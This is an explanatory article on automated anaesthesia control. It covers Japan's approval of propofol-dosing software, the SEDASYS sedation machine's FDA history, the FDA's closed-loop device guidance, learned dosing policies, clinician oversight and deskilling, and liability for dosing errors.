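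The anaesthetist sets a target concentration, adjusted for age, and the machine changes the vapour and the flow of fresh gas to reach it. The automation disengages when readings become unsafe, according to TopMedTalk's podcast series *ANESTHESIOLOGY® 2026*. The machine controls the drug's concentration, not its effect, so the anaesthetist must still choose a higher target for a patient who is resistant to the gas. But its sensor is much more reliable than a depth index. For example, a muscle relaxant does not change the concentration of gas in the patient's breath.

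TCI is simpler still, since it uses no feedback. A November 2026 episode of TopMedTalk attributes its absence from the US mainly to the money a company would have to invest in an FDA submission. The absence is therefore weak evidence that TCI is unsafe, but it does affect closed-loop designs. CONCERT-CL passes its targets to a TCI pump, so an American version would need approval for that pump as well, while a PID controller that sets the infusion rate directly would not need that extra approval.

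### What Japan's regulator accepted

Nihon Kohden designed its trial to show that the software was no worse than manual control. The software did better on the combined measure of sedation, pain relief and muscle relaxation, mostly because it kept muscle relaxation adequate for 91% of the time, compared with 72% under manual control. Sedation was adequate for 96% of the time with the software and 90% under manual control.

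The researchers barely assessed low blood pressure. They defined adequate pain relief as the absence of sudden rises in systolic pressure or heart rate, so a fall in pressure did not count against either group. Their list of adverse events includes pain from the procedure in 48 patients with the software and 55 without it, but no cases of hypotension. Hypotension is so common after induction that staff probably regarded it as routine and did not report it.

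Only two of the 60 patients in the automated group had severe illness. The PMDA therefore excluded patients with life-threatening illness from the approved use, along with pregnant women and patients having cardiovascular surgery or deliberate cooling. It also required a follow-up survey, which the company had thought unnecessary. The survey covers 150 patients at two hospitals, half with severe illness. Its size is based on a calculation that 59 patients give a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of an event that affects 5% of patients. For an event that affects one patient in 1,000, such as remembered awareness, 150 patients give only a 14% chance of seeing at least one case.

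The reviewers asked what would happen if anaesthetists used a painkiller other than remifentanil. Nihon Kohden replied that if the painkiller lowered the BIS, the software would reduce the propofol, so the patient would get neither too much nor too little. This holds only if the BIS follows the true depth of anaesthesia. Ketamine can raise the BIS, in which case the software would add propofol. The PMDA accepted that the immediate risk was low, but it required a warning that no trial evidence supports such combinations.

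The reviewers also worried that the proposed name, Robotic Anesthesia Software, might suggest that the product could replace anaesthetists. The committee chose the name "Syringe Pump Control Software for Assisting Total Intravenous Anesthesia".

### The rise and fall of SEDASYS

Ethicon, a division of Johnson & Johnson, developed SEDASYS so that a gastroenterologist and a nurse could give propofol without an anaesthetist during colonoscopy and examinations of the stomach through the mouth. Patients were meant to stay lightly sedated and able to respond, which is much easier to achieve than anaesthesia for surgery.

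The machine was only partly closed-loop. The clinician entered an infusion rate, and the machine gave a loading dose over three minutes and then held that rate. Feedback from the patient could reduce or stop the infusion but never increase it. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) lists these safeguards:

- The first maintenance rate could not exceed 75 micrograms per kilogram per minute. That is 4.5 mg/kg per hour, near the bottom of the 4 to 10 mg/kg per hour that the Japanese label gives for general anaesthesia.
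- The machine regularly played a sound and vibrated a handset, and the patient had to squeeze it. The response determined how far the clinician could raise the rate.
- If oxygen levels or breathing began to fall, the machine paused the infusion and later resumed it at a lower rate. If they fell further, it stopped until the clinician restarted it.
- The machine raised the oxygen flow from 2 to 8 litres a minute when blood oxygen saturation dropped below 96%, and to 12 litres at 88% or less.

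Low blood pressure set off an alarm but did not change the dose, because a reflex unrelated to propofol could have caused it.

Ethicon compared SEDASYS with the usual sedative and opioid injections in 1,000 patients in 2007. During colonoscopy, blood oxygen fell below 90% for more than 15 seconds in 5% of patients with the machine and 15% without it. During stomach examinations, this happened in 12% and 17%, and the trial's main measure of low oxygen showed no clear difference. Patients recovered in about three minutes with the machine and six or seven without it.

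The extra oxygen may explain part of the benefit. The comparison group was guaranteed only 2 litres a minute, whereas the machine increased the flow whenever saturation dropped. Pauses in breathing of more than 30 seconds were about equally common in the two groups (35% and 33% of colonoscopy patients). This suggests that the machine protected patients from the effects of these pauses more than it prevented them.

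Sedation became deeper than intended in 12 of 496 patients with SEDASYS and 5 of 504 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but it does not support the claim in Johnson & Johnson's *FDA Grants Premarket Approval (PMA) For The SEDASYS® System* (2013) that the machine reduced the risks of oversedation, unless those risks mean only low oxygen. The clinicians also had a button for extra doses and used it in 77% of colonoscopies. The machine required 90 seconds between these doses but allowed them even when the patient had stopped responding or breathing.

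An advisory panel backed the machine by eight votes to two in 2009. But the FDA rejected it in 2010, after groups of anaesthesiologists raised safety concerns, according to Citeline's *Ethicon Gains PMA For SEDASYS; Opens New Opportunity In GI Medicine*. The agency saw the episodes of deep sedation as a reason not to let people without training in general anaesthesia give propofol. Ethicon had proposed special training for them, but nobody had tested whether it protected patients.

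When the FDA approved SEDASYS in 2013, it limited the machine's use to adults who were healthy or had mild illness. An anaesthesia professional had to be immediately available, and the person managing the sedation could have no other task. Johnson & Johnson stopped selling the machine in 2016 because of poor sales, not a safety recall. The FDA's conditions probably hurt sales, since a clinic that must keep an anaesthesia professional nearby saves much less by buying a machine designed to work without one.

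### What the FDA and the international standard ask for

The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) draws heavily on IEC 60601-1-10, an international standard for developing closed-loop medical devices. Khodaei and colleagues note that the United States, Canada and the European Union all recognise versions of the standard. The FDA's recommendations are not binding and set no required performance limits, such as a maximum time above an index of 60. The manufacturer specifies how fast the system reaches its target, how far it overshoots, how long it takes to settle and how much error remains. It then has to show that the system meets those specifications in ordinary and worst-case patients.

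| FDA recommendation | What it could mean for propofol |
|---|---|
| Limit the dose | A maximum rate consistent with the drug's label, and a cap on propofol that has not yet taken effect |
| Warn when control is failing | An alarm if the pump runs at its maximum and the index does not fall, as with a disconnected line |
| Define fallback modes | A preset infusion if the sensor disconnects, with a message that explains the change |
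| Measure the sensor's errors | Tests of how muscle relaxants and electrocautery change the index |
| Keep a log | A record of doses, changes of mode and staff interventions |

Switching between automatic and manual control needs particular care. If the signal fails, the anaesthetist might inject 50 mg of propofol by hand. If the controller then resumes without a record of that injection, its predicted concentration will be too low and its upper safety bound will allow too much drug. The FDA therefore recommends that the machine prompt staff to enter what they gave in the meantime.

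A controller can also hide a patient's deterioration by compensating for it. Blood loss can make propofol more potent, and the controller would then lower the infusion to keep the index at 50. An anaesthetist adjusting the pump by hand might wonder why the patient needed less and less. With automatic control nobody makes those adjustments, so the display should show past doses as well as the current one.

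The FDA accepts that simulated patients can replace some animal and clinical studies. But it expects manufacturers to test a controller on a different model from the one they designed it with, and to check that model against data they did not use to build it. Yousefi and colleagues' blood pressure guard would not meet this expectation yet, because they tested it on the same patient models they built it from. Engineers can also connect the real pump and monitor to a simulated patient, which may reveal delays and hardware faults that a purely virtual test misses. The American military project tested EasyTIVA this way for possible use on casualties.

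If the instructions rely on a user to notice a danger and step in, the FDA wants tests showing that users do so. The agency suggests that testing in a simulator may not be enough, because some mistakes appear only in real use.

### Could a learned policy pass?

The FDA's recommendations do not cover machine learning in detail. Manufacturers should discuss their test plans with the agency in advance, describe the model and its training, and show that the patients in the training data resemble those the system is intended for.

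Cai and colleagues' policy would fail at an early stage because one of its inputs is the patient's average blood pressure over the whole operation, which isn't known until the operation ends. Li and colleagues trained and tested their policies in a simulator built from the same hospital records, so those policies would need to be tested in an independent simulator.

Schamberg and colleagues' network would be easier to examine than Cai and colleagues' policy because it has only four inputs, while the policy has 19. With 50 values for each input, the network would have 6.25 million combinations, few enough for a computer to check the dose it would give for each one. Engineers could then find any situation in which it infuses propofol into a patient who is already too deeply anesthetized. Even with ten values for each input, Cai and colleagues' policy would have ten billion billion combinations,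 too many to check.

Updates after approval can change the system that was tested. The Japanese software repeatedly re-estimates each patient's response to propofol, but it does so by a fixed rule, which can be tested before approval. Retraining a policy on data from new operations changes the rule itself. Under guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA lets manufacturers describe planned changes, and the tests each change must pass, in the original application, and then make those changes without applying again.

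For propofol, such a plan could require every new version to pass tests on the same virtual patients and recordings of past failures. These tests would catch gross errors but not a modest increase in awareness during surgery, since detecting even a doubling takes about 23,500 patients per group. The new training data would also be skewed. Once the software sets the doses in most operations, the records contain mainly those doses, and the exceptions come from difficult cases in which staff overrode it. The software would therefore learn little about whether a different dose might suit an ordinary patient better.

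### Is the person watching ready to take over?

The FDA warns of complacency, in which staff check a machine less often because they trust it, and of automation bias, in which they believe its output without verifying it. Staff may also lose track of the patient's state, or lose the skill to do the task themselves. Dussaussoy and colleagues found less frequent checks under automatic control, which may be a sign of complacency.

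Nihon Kohden argued that its software would ease anaesthetists' workload and reduce errors caused by fatigue. The PMDA replied that the software was unlikely to shorten working hours, because an anaesthetist still has to supervise it, and that the trial had not shown fewer errors. It agreed, though, that fewer manual steps might reduce mistakes.

Automation does not prevent some mistakes. For one patient in the trial's automated group, staff set up the remifentanil and rocuronium pumps in reverse order, and the researchers left this patient out of the main analysis. The exclusion is reasonable for measuring how well the software calculates doses, but a hospital deciding whether the whole system is safe should count such cases.

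Research in other fields suggests that judgement may fade faster than manual skill. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand, but many had trouble keeping track of their position and recognising faults without the automation. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied Polish doctors who had begun using AI to find growths in the bowel. When working without AI, the doctors found a potentially precancerous growth in 22% of colonoscopies, down from 28% before, though other changes over the same period could explain the drop. For an anaesthetist, the skill at risk is working out why the index is rising, since turning up a pump is easy.

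The time available for a takeover can be short. Suppose the propofol line disconnects soon after induction, when the blood and the brain are both at 3 mg/l. In the Marsh model, the blood concentration then falls by about 27% a minute at first, which happens to be close to the rate at which the brain follows the blood. If no drug flows back from other tissues, the concentration in the brain after t minutes is roughly:

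Ce = 3 × (1 + 0.27t) × e^(−0.27t)

About six minutes after the disconnection, the propofol concentration falls to 1.6 mg/l, the level at which patients on remifentanil typically wake. Propofol returning from the tissues would slow the fall, but some patients wake at higher concentrations. In that time, the index has to rise, and someone has to notice, find the disconnection and give more propofol.

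The FDA recommends letting trainees experience failures of the automation in practice sessions. The Japanese approval makes training a condition of use.

### One anaesthetist for several rooms?

The main argument for sharing an anaesthetist between patients is that there are too few of them. Japan has about 11,700 for 2.38 million operations under general anaesthesia a year, or roughly 200 each, and hospitals outside the cities struggle to recruit. If machines made the routine adjustments, one specialist might be able to oversee several patients. SEDASYS came close to this arrangement, with an anaesthesia professional nearby instead of in the room. But its patients were fairly healthy and only lightly sedated, and each had a trained person whose only job was to watch the sedation.

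The main objection is that two patients may need help at once. If each of four rooms independently needs the specialist 10% of the time, then when one room needs help, there is a 27% chance that at least one of the others does too. In practice, these needs overlap more often than that, because many operations start at the same time of day and induction is the busiest phase.

Burns and colleagues used records from 23 American hospitals to study staffing in *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* (2022). After adjustment for risk, 5.1% of patients died or had serious complications when the anaesthesiologist covered one to two overlapping operations, compared with 5.8% for three to four. Unrecorded differences between the patients or hospitals may explain part of this gap. Other anaesthesia staff also cared for these patients directly. A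 propofol controller cannot open an airway or notice blood on the floor, so it is a poor substitute for those staff, though it could reduce their workload.

### Who is responsible for a dosing error?

Liability for an injury depends on the country and the cause. In general, clinicians and hospitals are liable for careless use and manufacturers for defective products, and one injury can involve both. The claim is mainly against the hospital or clinician if a line comes loose and staff ignore the alarm, and mainly against the manufacturer if a software fault keeps the pump off while the index rises.

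Responsibility is harder to assign when the index is falsely low in a paralysed patient, because the monitor and the controller may both have worked as designed. A court would probably consider whether the manufacturer had tested for the error and warned about it, and whether a competent anaesthetist would have noticed it. A clear warning shifts some responsibility to the anaesthetist, but this is fair only if the anaesthetist could realistically have acted on it.

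In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that federal law blocks many state-law claims against makers of devices with premarket approval, the route that SEDASYS took. Patients can still sue if the manufacturer departed from what the FDA approved. This leaves the hospital and the clinician more exposed to liability. European law is moving toward greater manufacturer liability. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly covers software and keeps manufacturers liable for defects introduced by updates under their control. It also allows courts to presume a defect when technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove, which could help a patient harmed by a learned policy that nobody can fully explain.
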